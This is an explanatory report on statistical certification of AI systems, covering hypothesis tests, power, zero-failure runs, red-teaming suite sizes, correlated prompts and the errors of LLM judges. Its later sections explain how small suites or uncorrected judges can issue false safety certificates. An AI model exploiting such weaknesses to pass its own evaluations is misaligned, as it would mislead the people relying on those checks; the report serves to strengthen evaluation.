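# False certification and statistical power in certifying AI systems with imperfect judges

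## What a certification test decides

A certification test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether an AI system fails rarely enough for people to rely on it. The tester draws a random sample of the system's outputs, identifies the failures, and issues a certificate if there are few enough. A failure might be a wrong answer or an insulting reply, depending on what the certificate is for. Because the tester sees only a sample, the test can certify an unreliable system or fail to certify a reliable one by chance.

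Suppose a developer wants a certificate for a chatbot. The chatbot's failure rate, r, is the share of its outputs that fail over a stated distribution of inputs, such as the questions customers send in an ordinary week. The certificate applies only to that distribution. The same chatbot could fail on 5% of ordinary questions and 40% of questions from people trying to trick it, so a certificate earned on ordinary questions is not evidence of how it handles hostile ones.

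Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate, r, is 5%, though nobody running the test knows this. The tester counts the chatbot as reliable enough to certify if r is below a threshold, τ (tau), of 10%. People then read 200 randomly chosen outputs and label 10 of them failures.

### Two hypotheses and two errors

A statistical test sets two hypotheses against each other. The tester keeps the null hypothesis unless the data are very hard to square with it, and in that case adopts the alternative. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set up the two hypotheses for language models in this way:

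- Null hypothesis: r ≥ τ (the failure rate is at or above the threshold).
- Alternative hypothesis: r < τ (the failure rate is below the threshold).

Rejecting the null hypothesis means issuing the certificate. The tester can go wrong in two ways.

| | True failure rate at or above 10% | True failure rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester issues the certificate** | False certification (type-I error) | Correct |
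| **Tester refuses the certificate** | Correct | Reliable system goes without (type-II error) |

Before looking at any data, the tester picks a significance level, written α, which is the highest probability of false certification that the test may have. In the example α is 5%, and this settles the cut-off. A system that fails on exactly 10% of its outputs will produce 12 or fewer failures in a sample of 200 about 3.2% of the time, and 13 or fewer about 5.7% of the time. So the test certifies at 12 failures and refuses at 13. The chatbot, with 10, gets its certificate. (Readers who turn to the paper by Feng and colleagues will find α standing for the threshold there, and the Greek letter ζ for the significance level.)

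The null hypothesis covers every failure rate from 10% upwards, but the calculation uses only 10% because that is the worst case: no system in the null hypothesis is more likely to pass than one exactly on the threshold. A system that fails 15% of the time would produce 12 or fewer failures in fewer than one test in ten thousand. Feng and colleagues use the same worst case in their proofs.

Power is the probability that the test certifies a system whose failure rate is below the threshold, or one minus the probability of a type-II error. A tester can choose α, but power depends on how far below the threshold the system lies and on the number of labels. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 9% qualifies for certification just as one at 5% does, but with 200 labels it would pass the test only about 8% of the time.

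Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this framework around 1930. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they compared the two errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They held that investigators could use mathematics to work out how to control both risks, but had to decide for themselves how to balance them.

### Why the null hypothesis says "unsafe"

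The tester could instead have presumed the chatbot safe until the data showed otherwise. People who check equipment for radioactivity before it leaves a nuclear site face the same choice. EPA's *Develop A Survey Design* (2015), a chapter of their manual, which US agencies issued in 2009, calls the two options "Scenario A" and "Scenario B". The null hypothesis is that the radioactivity is at or above the limit in Scenario A, and at or below it in Scenario B. According to the chapter, choosing the null hypothesis also settles the burden of proof.

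Both scenarios apply to the chatbot. If the null hypothesis is "unsafe", the chatbot passes only with at most 12 failures in 200. If the null hypothesis is "safe", the tester refuses the certificate only when there are too many failures to be consistent with a 10% failure rate, which at the same 5% significance level means 28 or more. A system with 13 to 27 failures therefore fails the first test and passes the second on the same data.

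The contrast is starker with a sample of only 10 outputs. With "unsafe" as the null hypothesis, no result can lead to certification, because a system exactly at the threshold has about a 35% chance of producing 10 outputs without a failure. With "safe" as the null hypothesis, the tester rejects a system only if it fails at least four times. A system with a true failure rate of 20%, twice the threshold, passes that test 88% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 30% passes 65% of the time. Under this null hypothesis, a tester who collects no data cannot reject any system.

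EPA's *Evaluate the Survey Results* (2015), a later chapter of the same manual, explains that low power holds back more clean equipment in Scenario A and releases more contaminated equipment in Scenario B. This difference is the main argument for the "unsafe" null hypothesis wherever a false certificate does more harm than a refused one. The "unsafe" null also gives developers a reason to pay for more labels, because they must overturn it, whereas a developer who starts from "safe" does best by testing as little as possible.

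In its review of a companion manual for contaminated sites, the EPA's Science Advisory Board (2025) supported including Scenario B, in which a site "meets the release criteria until proven otherwise". This scenario is much more defensible with a second requirement, which the equipment manual includes. The surveyor negotiates with the regulator to set a level of radioactivity above the limit, then caps the probability of missing contamination at that level. For the chatbot, the test might have to detect a failure rate of 20% at least 95% of the time, and ten labels are far too few for that.

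AI developers often report results in the more lenient form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a decline in one category of its image tests as "not statistically significant". The implied null hypothesis is that the new model is no worse than the old one. The smaller the test set, the harder that hypothesis is to reject, so failing to reject it is weak evidence of safety. In a later note on the card's alignment evaluations, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

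### The reversed names in acceptance sampling

Manufacturers have long used a similar procedure called acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks some items from a lot and then accepts or rejects the whole lot. Much of the useful mathematics comes from acceptance sampling, but the names of the errors are usually swapped there.

In acceptance sampling, the null hypothesis is usually that the lot is good, so a type-I error means rejecting a good lot. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, calls the chance of this error the producer's risk and the chance of a type-II error, accepting a bad lot, the consumer's risk. In AI certification, the null hypothesis is that the system is bad, so a type-I error means accepting a bad system and α limits the consumer's risk. Whether a promise to keep type-I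 error below 5% protects the public or the manufacturer therefore depends on the null hypothesis.

If both error rates have the same limit, swapping the null and alternative hypotheses changes only their names, not the requirements on the test. Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021) point this out in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, where they design sampling plans for the European rules on utility meters, taximeters and other measuring instruments. Their null hypothesis is that at most 1% of the instruments in a lot are faulty, their alternative is that at least 7% are, and they limit both error rates to 5%. For a very large lot, the smallest plan that meets these limits inspects 109 instruments and accepts the lot if no more than 3 are faulty. It rejects a lot with 1% faulty instruments 2.4% of the time and accepts a lot with 7% faulty instruments 4.9% of the time.

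The choice of null hypothesis really matters when the tester guarantees a limit on only one of the two errors. The chatbot's test guarantees a false certification rate under 5% but doesn't limit how often it rejects a chatbot that meets the standard. This can be expensive for producers. Klauenberg and colleagues describe an older official reading of the European rules that put no limit on the producer's risk. Sampling plans designed to fit that reading could reject batches of acceptable quality as much as 35% of the time.

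### The judge and the two datasets

Two hundred labels are not many, and human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Testers therefore give most of the labelling to a judge, an AI model that labels outputs as failures or passes. For instance, OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 system card that it scored answers with "LLM-based grading models" (an LLM is a large language model). In the example, a judge labels 100,000 of the chatbot's outputs.

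Two numbers describe how well a judge does this. The detection rate, written s, is the share of true failures that the judge flags, and here it is 90%. The false-alarm rate, written f, is the share of good outputs that the judge wrongly flags, here 2%. Papers on machine learning usually call them the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and medical researchers call s the sensitivity of a test. With a true failure rate of 5%, the judge's labels would come out roughly like this:

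| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True failures** | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| **Good outputs** | 1,900 | 93,100 | 95,000 |
| **All outputs** | 6,400 | 93,600 | 100,000 |

The flag rate, written q, is the share of all outputs that the judge flags, which is 6.4% here. It follows from the other three quantities:

q = f + (s − f)r = 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.064

Because most outputs are good, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The share of outputs that the judge flags is therefore not the system's failure rate.

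In practice, the tester has to estimate s and f by running the judge on the 200 outputs that people have already labelled. These outputs, which then have both human and judge labels, make up the calibration set. The judge should flag about 9 of the 10 failures in this set and about 4 of the 190 passes. The estimate of s, which the tester needs to interpret 100,000 labels, is therefore based on only ten failures, and a different judge label on one of them would change it by ten percentage points.

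The tester now has a small dataset of human labels and a large dataset of judge labels, and can use them in several ways. A human-only test uses just the human labels. A judge-corrected test, which Feng and colleagues call noisy hypothesis testing, compares the judge's flag rate with a cut-off that allows for the judge's estimated errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the failure rate from the human labels and uses the judge labels to reduce that estimate's variance from sample to sample. All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Feng and colleagues warn that if the labellers share a bias, the certificate will reflect it.

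### A certificate, an estimate and a probability

A certificate is a yes-or-no verdict, while an estimate is a number. For example, 10 failures in 200 outputs give an estimated failure rate of 5%, with an upper limit of about 8.3% at 95% confidence. The human-only test certifies a chatbot exactly when this upper limit is below the threshold. The certificate carries less information than the estimate, because someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the chatbot fails 1% or 8% of the time.

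In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) studied how to check batches of human-labelled data for mistakes. Deciding whether to accept or reject each batch took up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating its error rate with a confidence interval.

Developers also publish estimates without any certificate. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations, then labelled the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns "would be graded as violating" its harassment policy. This figure describes what the grader would flag, and OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The forecast has no threshold and no limit on the probability of wrongly calling the model safe.

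Neither a certificate nor an estimate gives the probability that the system is safe. With α at 5%, at most 5% of the unreliable systems that take the test will get a certificate, but more than 5% of certified systems may be unreliable. If every system tested were unreliable, for example, every certificate would be false. Neyman and Pearson described a test as a rule of behaviour that limits how often its user goes wrong in the long run but does not show whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case.

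Specialists also make this mistake. Klie and colleagues correctly define the consumer's risk, β, as the probability of accepting a bad batch, but then write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of β". Taken literally, this means that if β is 5%, an accepted batch is almost certainly worse than the acceptable level. Replacing β with 1 − β would not fix the sentence, because the share of accepted batches that are bad also depends on what share of the submitted batches were bad.

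## Threshold, significance level and power when every label is correct

In the human-only test, the tester compares the failure rate among the 200 human-labelled outputs with a cut-off somewhat below the threshold. The gap between the cut-off and the threshold allows for chance variation in the sample, and its size depends on the significance level and the number of labels.

### The cut-off and the power

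Take a system that fails at exactly the threshold rate, τ. Its observed failure rate will average τ over many samples of n outputs, with a standard deviation of √(τ(1 − τ)/n). In the chatbot's test that is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.12 percentage points. With 200 labels the variation roughly follows the normal (bell-shaped) curve, and a normal quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average only 5% of the time. For α = 5%, the cut-off is therefore

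c = τ − z√(τ(1 − τ)/n) = 0.10 − 1.645 × 0.0212 = 0.0651

where z is 1.645 for α = 5% and 2.326 for α = 1%. Feng and colleagues give the same cut-off with a plus sign, so their z stands for a negative number.

Power follows from the same reasoning, applied to a system that deserves the certificate. Its observed rate averages r, with a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/n), and it passes if that observed rate is at or below c:

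power = Φ((c − r) / √(r(1 − r)/n))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the chatbot, with r = 5%, the term in brackets is (0.0651 − 0.05)/0.0154 = 0.98, so the power is about 84%.

This cut-off is an approximation. It equals 13.02 failures in 200, so a tester who relied on it would certify a system with up to 13 failures. The exact (binomial) probability of false certification is then 5.7%, slightly above α. Feng and colleagues prove that this test limits false certification to α plus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so their guarantee allows for the excess. The exact test allows at most 12 failures, and the chatbot passes it 80% of the time.

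The tester can make the test stricter by lowering α or by lowering τ. Either change costs a lot of power, even though the chatbot is no worse than before:

| Threshold τ | Significance level α | Most failures allowed in 200 (exact test) | Power, normal formula | Power, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 12 | 84% | 80% |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 52% | 58% |
| 8% | 5% | 9 | 46% | 45% |
| 8% | 1% | 7 | 17% | 21% |

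The two power columns differ slightly because failures come in whole numbers, while the normal curve treats the count as continuous. Both columns show that if a tester lowers the threshold by two percentage points and reduces α to 1%, the chatbot will probably fail the test, even though its failure rate is still well under the new threshold.

### How many labels a given power takes

The tester can get the power back by buying labels. Fixing the power and solving for n gives

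n = [(z√(τ(1 − τ)) + z′√(r(1 − r))) / (τ − r)]²

where z′ is 0.842 for 80% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, another page of the statistics handbook, derives this formula for a manager who wants to notice if defects rise from 10% to 20%, and the arithmetic is the same for a failure rate below the threshold. The chatbot needs 184 labels. At α = 1% it needs 311, and at τ = 8%, with α back at 5%, it needs 441. NIST also gives a correction for whole numbers, which adds 1/(τ − r) to the total. That raises 184 to 204, in line with the exact power of 80% at 200 labels.

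The gap between the threshold and the true failure rate has the largest effect on the number of labels needed, because the formula squares it. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of n, so a tester needs about four times as many labels to detect a gap half as wide with the same power. For 80% power, the tester would need 59 labels for a chatbot with a 2% failure rate, 819 for one at 7.5% and 5,393 for one at 9%. A developer whose system is just under the threshold may therefore find it cheaper to improve the system than to pay for the labels needed to certify it as it is.

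No number of labels gives good power for every system that qualifies. As r approaches τ, power falls towards α, so a system with a 9.99% failure rate passes about as often as one with a 10% failure rate. Testers who want to promise developers a fair chance of passing have to state the highest failure rate the promise covers.

### Certifying only on a clean run

The normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, is least accurate when failures are few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual version, in which the evaluator computes the standard error from the observed rate, on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. When there are no failures, the standard error and the upper limit on the failure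 rate are both zero, so a tester relying on that limit could certify a system at any threshold after three good answers.

The cut-off formula above doesn't collapse in this way, because it uses the variance at the threshold, but it is still too lenient. At a 10% threshold, it would certify a system after 25 outputs without a failure, and a system exactly on the threshold has a 7.2% chance of producing such a run. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, which corresponds to this cut-off, over the exact interval, which they consider too wide. That is reasonable advice for reporting an estimate, but a certificate comes with a stated limit on false certification, and only the exact calculation is sure to stay within it.

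For a clean run the exact calculation is short. A system on the threshold produces n good outputs in a row with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ. To keep this at or below α, the tester needs

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − τ)

With α = 5%, certification requires at least 29 outputs without a failure for a threshold τ of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. For low thresholds, this number is close to 3/τ because ln 0.05 is about −3. The same approximation gives the rule of three, by which the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n outputs without a failure.

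The zero-failure test needs the fewest outputs to certify a system of any test with the same α and τ, since no result is better than zero failures. But it trades power for this smaller sample. Its power is (1 − r)ⁿ, so with 299 outputs and a threshold of 1%, a system that fails 0.5% of the time passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% of the time passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system needs a failure rate of about 0.017%, almost sixty times lower than the threshold. That ratio is nearly the same for any zero-failure test with α = 5% and a low threshold.

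If the tester allows no failures, the chatbot in the running example would pass a 29-output test 23% of the time, but it would pass a 200-output test only about once in 28,000 tests. Extra labels help a qualified system only if the tester also allows more failures. The zero-failure rule also needs labellers who almost never mark a good output as a failure, since one such mistake is enough to deny the system a certificate.

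### What a few permitted failures buy

The European plans for measuring instruments show how much it helps to permit a few failures. Under these plans, a lot should usually pass if 1% of its instruments are faulty and usually fail if 7% are. In *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, Müller (2019) calculated how several plans perform on very large lots. The table also includes the 109-instrument plan of Klauenberg and colleagues.

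| Instruments inspected | Faulty ones allowed | Rejects a lot with 1% faulty | Accepts a lot with 7% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 34.4% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 0 | 39.5% | 2.7% |
| 66 | 1 | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| 88 | 2 | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 109 | 3 | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| 138 | 3 | 5.1% | 1.1% |

The 42-item plan follows from the zero-failure formula, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.93 rounds up to 42. It protects consumers as the rules require, but it rejects 34.4% of lots whose fault rate is one seventh of the limit. The 50-item plan, from a widely used international standard, rejects even more of them. Testing 88 instruments and allowing two faulty ones keeps the consumer's risk about the same and cuts the producer's risk, which is the rejection rate for these lots, to 5.9%.

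The official guidance has since changed. WELMEC (2023), the association of Europe's legal measurement authorities, caps both risks at 5% in its guide to these sampling plans and recommends the 109-item plan for lots of 1,500 or more. It keeps zero-failure plans only for lots of fewer than 100 instruments. One faulty instrument is more than 1% of a lot that small, so a lot that meets the 1% standard has no faulty instruments and can't fail. AI developers don't have this protection, because a chatbot can produce outputs indefinitely and nearly every system fails sometimes.

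For an AI system with a 1% threshold, a test that allows no failures needs 299 outputs, one that allows one failure needs 473, and one that allows five needs 1,049. A system with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 22%, 32% and 57% chance of passing these tests, respectively. The tester needs close to 2,000 outputs to raise that chance to 80%.

### An audit of red-teaming suites

In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful outputs, often with a fixed suite of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated, without running any models, the probability of a clean run (no harmful outputs) on each of eight widely used suites. The calculation used the number of prompts in the suite and an assumed true harm rate. If the assumed rate is also the threshold, the probability of a clean run is the probability of false certification for a tester who certifies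 on that result.

| Prompts | True harm rate 1% | True harm rate 0.1% | True harm rate 0.01% | 95% upper limit after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (XSTest) | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 1.2% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 0.57% |
| 2,100 (SafetyBench) | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 (no suite this large) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 0.03% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand would get through AdvBench with no harmful answers more often than not. Kaur concludes that such suites are informative about common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur recommends that developers publish the upper limit on the harm rate instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

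The table uses the benchmarks only for their sample sizes. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so a clean run on either provides little evidence about harmful replies. Kaur acknowledges this but defends the comparison, arguing that developers cite all eight benchmarks to support the same kind of claim.

A clean-run test with 520 prompts and a 1% threshold has 59.4% power to certify a model with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold. Since 520 is more than the 473 prompts needed to allow one harmful output, the tester could allow one and still keep the false certification rate to 3.4%. The model with the 0.1% harm rate would then pass 90% of the time.

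Kaur uses "power" differently, to mean the chance of detecting that a new model's harm rate is half that of an old one. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, that chance is 22.6% with AdvBench and 59.3% with SafetyBench, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. A suite that is large enough to certify a model at 1% can therefore be far too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor.

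Kaur also argues that for some harms no suite of feasible size would help. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is p with the hypothesis that it is half of p. A clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ. With 520 prompts and p = 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, so the odds barely change. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum and finds that if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean run of that length doesn't halve the odds. The conclusion depends on that maximum, which is an assumption about cost. By the stricter standard of this section, 100,000 clean outputs can certify a threshold of about 0.003%. Cheap automatic labels could extend the run, but they would introduce the judge's errors.

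A larger suite would not fix a mismatch between its prompts and real use. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the result does not show how well the suites represent real attacks.

### When the trials are not independent

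Every calculation so far assumes that the outputs are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Red-teaming suites often violate this assumption because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates, and a model that fails on one variation is likely to fail on others.

Statisticians measure the information lost to correlation with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the chatbot's 200 labels carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. If the tester keeps the cut-off of 12 failures, the probability of certifying a system exactly on the threshold rises from 3.2% to roughly 9%.

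Clean runs are also more likely, because failures are concentrated in fewer families. Suppose a system whose true failure rate is exactly the 1% threshold faces 300 prompts in 30 families of ten, again with a correlation of 0.1. If the failure rate varies between families according to a beta distribution, a standard model for such data, the chance of a clean run rises from 4.9% to about 12%. Putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula would instead give 20%. Kaur warns against this shortcut and recommends modelling the families directly. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual standard-error correction for clustered questions also gives unreliable intervals in small samples.

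Taking several outputs from each prompt creates the same problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled each prompt three times per model. The average failure rate was roughly 7% to 11% for three models and 32% for a fourth, yet 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs had no failures. If each model had been equally likely to fail on every prompt, at most about 68% of the pairs would be expected to have no failures. A small group of prompts produced most of the failures, and some of them failed all three times.

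Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, shows how this can make a published result unclear. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produced harm. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the share of those that were harmful because Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 were.

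A tester can avoid most of this by drawing each prompt independently from the stated distribution and taking one output from it. Each output then fails with probability r, however unevenly failures are spread over prompts, and the formulas hold. This design measures the overall failure rate but reveals little about any single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that sampling repeatedly from apparently safe models eventually produced a harmful output for many more prompts than sampling once did.

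## What judge errors do to a test that ignores them

The simplest way to use a judge is to treat its labels as if people had made them. The tester runs the human-only test on the judge's 100,000 labels and compares the flag rate, q, with the cut-off. Feng and colleagues observe that most current evaluations take a judge's output as ground truth. Using so many labels nearly eliminates sampling error but does not correct the judge's mistakes.

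### The shifted threshold

The flag rate is the sum of the failures the judge catches, a share sr of all outputs, and its false alarms, a share f(1 − r):

q = sr + f(1 − r) = f + (s − f)r

The uncorrected test certifies a system when q is clearly below τ. If the judge flags failures more often than good outputs (s > f), then q < τ means the same as

r < (τ − f) / (s − f)

The right-hand side is the effective threshold, the failure rate at which the uncorrected test switches from certifying to refusing when it has plenty of labels. In the running example it is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.88, or 9.1%, so the test is a little stricter than the intended 10%. The chatbot's flag rate of 6.4% is far below the cut-off of 9.8%, so the chatbot almost surely passes. A system with a 9.5% failure rate also meets the 10% requirement, but the judge would flag 10.4% of its outputs and the test would almost surely refuse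 it.

This result is mild only because the judge's two kinds of mistake partly cancel. In 1,000 outputs from a system exactly on the 10% threshold, the judge would miss 10 failures and raise 18 false alarms. The uncorrected test keeps false certification within its limit only if, at the threshold, the judge raises at least as many false alarms as it misses failures (f(1 − τ) ≥ τ(1 − s)). Checking this requires estimates of s and f, which the tester could use to correct the test instead.

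Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same identity for accuracy instead of failure rate. Their example is a judge that misses 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates the failure rate of any system that fails less than 25% of the time and understates it for any system that fails more often. A system that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 16% of the time, and one that fails 50% appears to fail 40%.

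### Missed failures and false alarms

Suppose the threshold is still 10%, but the judge detects only 70% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The effective threshold is then 0.09/0.69, or 13%. A system with a 12% failure rate should not get a certificate, but the judge flags only 9.3% of its outputs. With 100,000 judge labels, the uncorrected test will almost certainly certify it, although α is supposed to limit the probability of that error to 5%.

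False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the judge wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. A system that never fails would have a flag rate of 5%, so the test would treat it as exactly on the threshold and certify it at most about 5% of the time. A system that sometimes fails would be certified even less often. For example, a system that fails 1% of the time would pass a human-only test with 200 labels about 95% of the time. But if the judge also detects 90% of failures, it flags 5.9% of that system's outputs, which is above the threshold.

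The table gives the probability that the uncorrected test certifies each system, using the normal formula.

| Judge labels | Unreliable system: r = 12%, τ = 10% (s = 70%, f = 1%) | Reliable system: r = 1%, τ = 5% (s = 90%, f = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 78% | under 0.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Extra labels make the wrong verdict more certain in both columns, because they measure q more precisely and q is on the wrong side of the threshold. With a few hundred judge labels, sampling error gives the tester some accidental protection because it keeps the cut-off well below the threshold, but that margin is gone with 100,000 labels.

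### Inspection errors in acceptance sampling

Quality engineers studied the same problem with human inspectors. The thesis *An investigation of the effects of two types of inspector error* criticizes classical sampling plans for assuming a perfect inspector, since real inspectors sometimes call good items bad and bad items good. By the early 1970s, researchers were accounting for both errors in the plans. Thomas and Kumar (2023), in *Design of generalized fuzzy multiple deferred state (GFMDS) sampling plan for attributes*, credit Collins, Case and Bennett with adapting the single-sample plan in 1973. A Virginia Polytechnic dissertation, *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), derived the probability of accepting a lot under both errors and examined the extra cost of using a plan that ignores them. Hoag, Foote and Mount-Campbell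 analysed how inspector errors change the type I and type II error probabilities of single-sample and sequential plans.

Some of this literature uses "type I error" and "type II error" for mistakes about single items. In the 1974 dissertation, a type I error is an inspector calling a good item bad. In this report's terms, that is a false alarm, not a false certification.

Kotz and Johnson (1981) give the flag-rate identity in *Incomplete and False Identification Distributions*. They show that, for a large lot, the number of items an inspector calls defective follows a binomial distribution. Its rate is the share of defective items times the detection rate, plus the share of good items times the false-alarm rate. They also remark that the distribution is quite sensitive to the false-alarm rate.

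Kotz, Johnson and Rodriguez (1983), in *Inspection Errors in Link Sampling*, calculated how inspection errors affect several sampling plans. In one plan, the inspector checks 20 items from a lot of 100, accepts the lot if at most one seems defective, and rejects it if more than five do. Otherwise, the inspector checks 40 more and accepts the lot if at most five of the 60 seem defective.

| Inspector | Accepts a lot with 5% defective | Accepts a lot with 10% defective |
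|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 53% |
| Misses a quarter of defective items | 100% | 82% |
| Calls 10% of good items defective | 22% | 8% |
| Makes both mistakes | 30% | 15% |

An inspector who makes no mistakes always accepts the better lot, because it has only five defective items and the count can't exceed five. False alarms cut its chance of being accepted to 22%. Missed defects make the worse lot more likely to be accepted, but when the inspector makes both mistakes, the false alarms matter more because at least 90 of the 100 items are good.

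Much lower false-alarm rates still distort results when defects are rare. Thomas and Kumar consider a plan to inspect 87 items, with an inspector who misses 8% of defective items and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. If 1% of the items in a lot are defective, 1.9% appear to be, and the lot's chance of acceptance falls from 95% to 66%.

### Does high agreement with humans make a judge safe to use?

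Researchers who run statistical tests on raw judge scores usually defend the practice by reporting that the judge agreed well with people on a small sample. They treat high agreement as a reason to analyse the judge's scores as though they were human ones. Arawjo (2026) tested this defence with simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

Arawjo simulated experiments that compared groups, such as the outputs of two models, whose true average scores were equal, so any significant difference was a false positive. The scores were pass/fail, continuous from 0 to 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. Arawjo gave the simulated judges varying amounts of random noise and systematic bias, then ran standard tests on their scores at the 5% level, repeating each scenario 200 times. Across the scenarios with continuous scores and ratings, each of nine common tests had an average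 false positive rate between 15% and 17%.

High agreement between the judge and humans often did not prevent false positives. On the 1-to-5 ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures where 1 is perfect, a range researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. On continuous scores, the risk of a false positive rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human scores.

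For pass/fail labels, the kind a certification test uses, agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. As one would expect, a higher κ meant fewer false positives, but the false positive rate was still about 37% at κ = 0.81.

Random noise lowers a judge's agreement with people, but it also makes every difference between groups harder to detect, including false differences that the judge's bias creates. If two judges have the same bias, the less noisy one therefore agrees better with people but produces more false positives. Simulated judges with noise but no bias had a false positive rate near 5% at every level of agreement, which is consistent with this explanation.

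Arawjo also reproduced the problem with real data, using 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six AI judges and compared them with human scores for 30 essays per topic. Agreement was 0.66 on a version of κ for ratings, which counts as "substantial". Yet a standard test on the judges' scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The judges had mainly overrated essays on "Being busy" and slightly underrated those on "Distance learning". When Arawjo redrew the 30 essays per topic 300 times, median agreement was 0.63, so a researcher who repeated the check would usually have found substantial agreement again.

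A biased judge can also hide a real difference. In Arawjo's constructed example, new instructions improve an AI system's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also make it shorter, and the judge favours long answers. The judge's scores for 60 practice sessions show no improvement, although its agreement with the human labels is 0.83.

### Why a certificate needs both error rates

Arawjo's tests compare groups, whereas certification compares one system with a fixed threshold. A bias that is the same for every group cancels out when the groups are compared. With pass/fail labels, if the judge has the same s and f for two systems, their flag rates differ by (s − f) times the difference in their failure rates. Two equally reliable systems then have equal flag rates, so the judge causes false positives only if s or f differs between the systems.

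A certification test has no second system to cancel the bias. A judge that makes the same mistakes on every system can still shift the threshold from 10% to 13%. Arawjo's false positive rates are therefore not estimates of how often an uncorrected test issues false certificates. That depends on s, f and the system's failure rate, and a single agreement figure doesn't determine s and f. The three judges below have the same κ on outputs with a 5% failure rate:

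| Detection rate s | False-alarm rate f | Share of labels matching humans | κ | Effective threshold when τ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0% | 98.3% | 0.78 | 15.4% |
| 90% | 2% | 97.6% | 0.78 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 2.8% | 97.3% | 0.78 | 7.4% |

The judge that agrees most often with the human labels would certify systems that fail 15% of the time. When failures are rare, missing a third of them barely lowers overall agreement. A judge that never flagged anything would match 95% of the human labels, and the uncorrected test would certify every system it labelled. That judge's κ would be zero, which would reveal the problem, but κ doesn't distinguish between the three judges in the table.

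A judge's κ also depends on the share of failures in the validation sample. With the same s and f, the judge in the running example has a κ of 0.88 when half the outputs fail, 0.78 when 5% fail and 0.46 when 1% fail. A developer could raise a judge's reported κ just by validating it on a sample with more failures.

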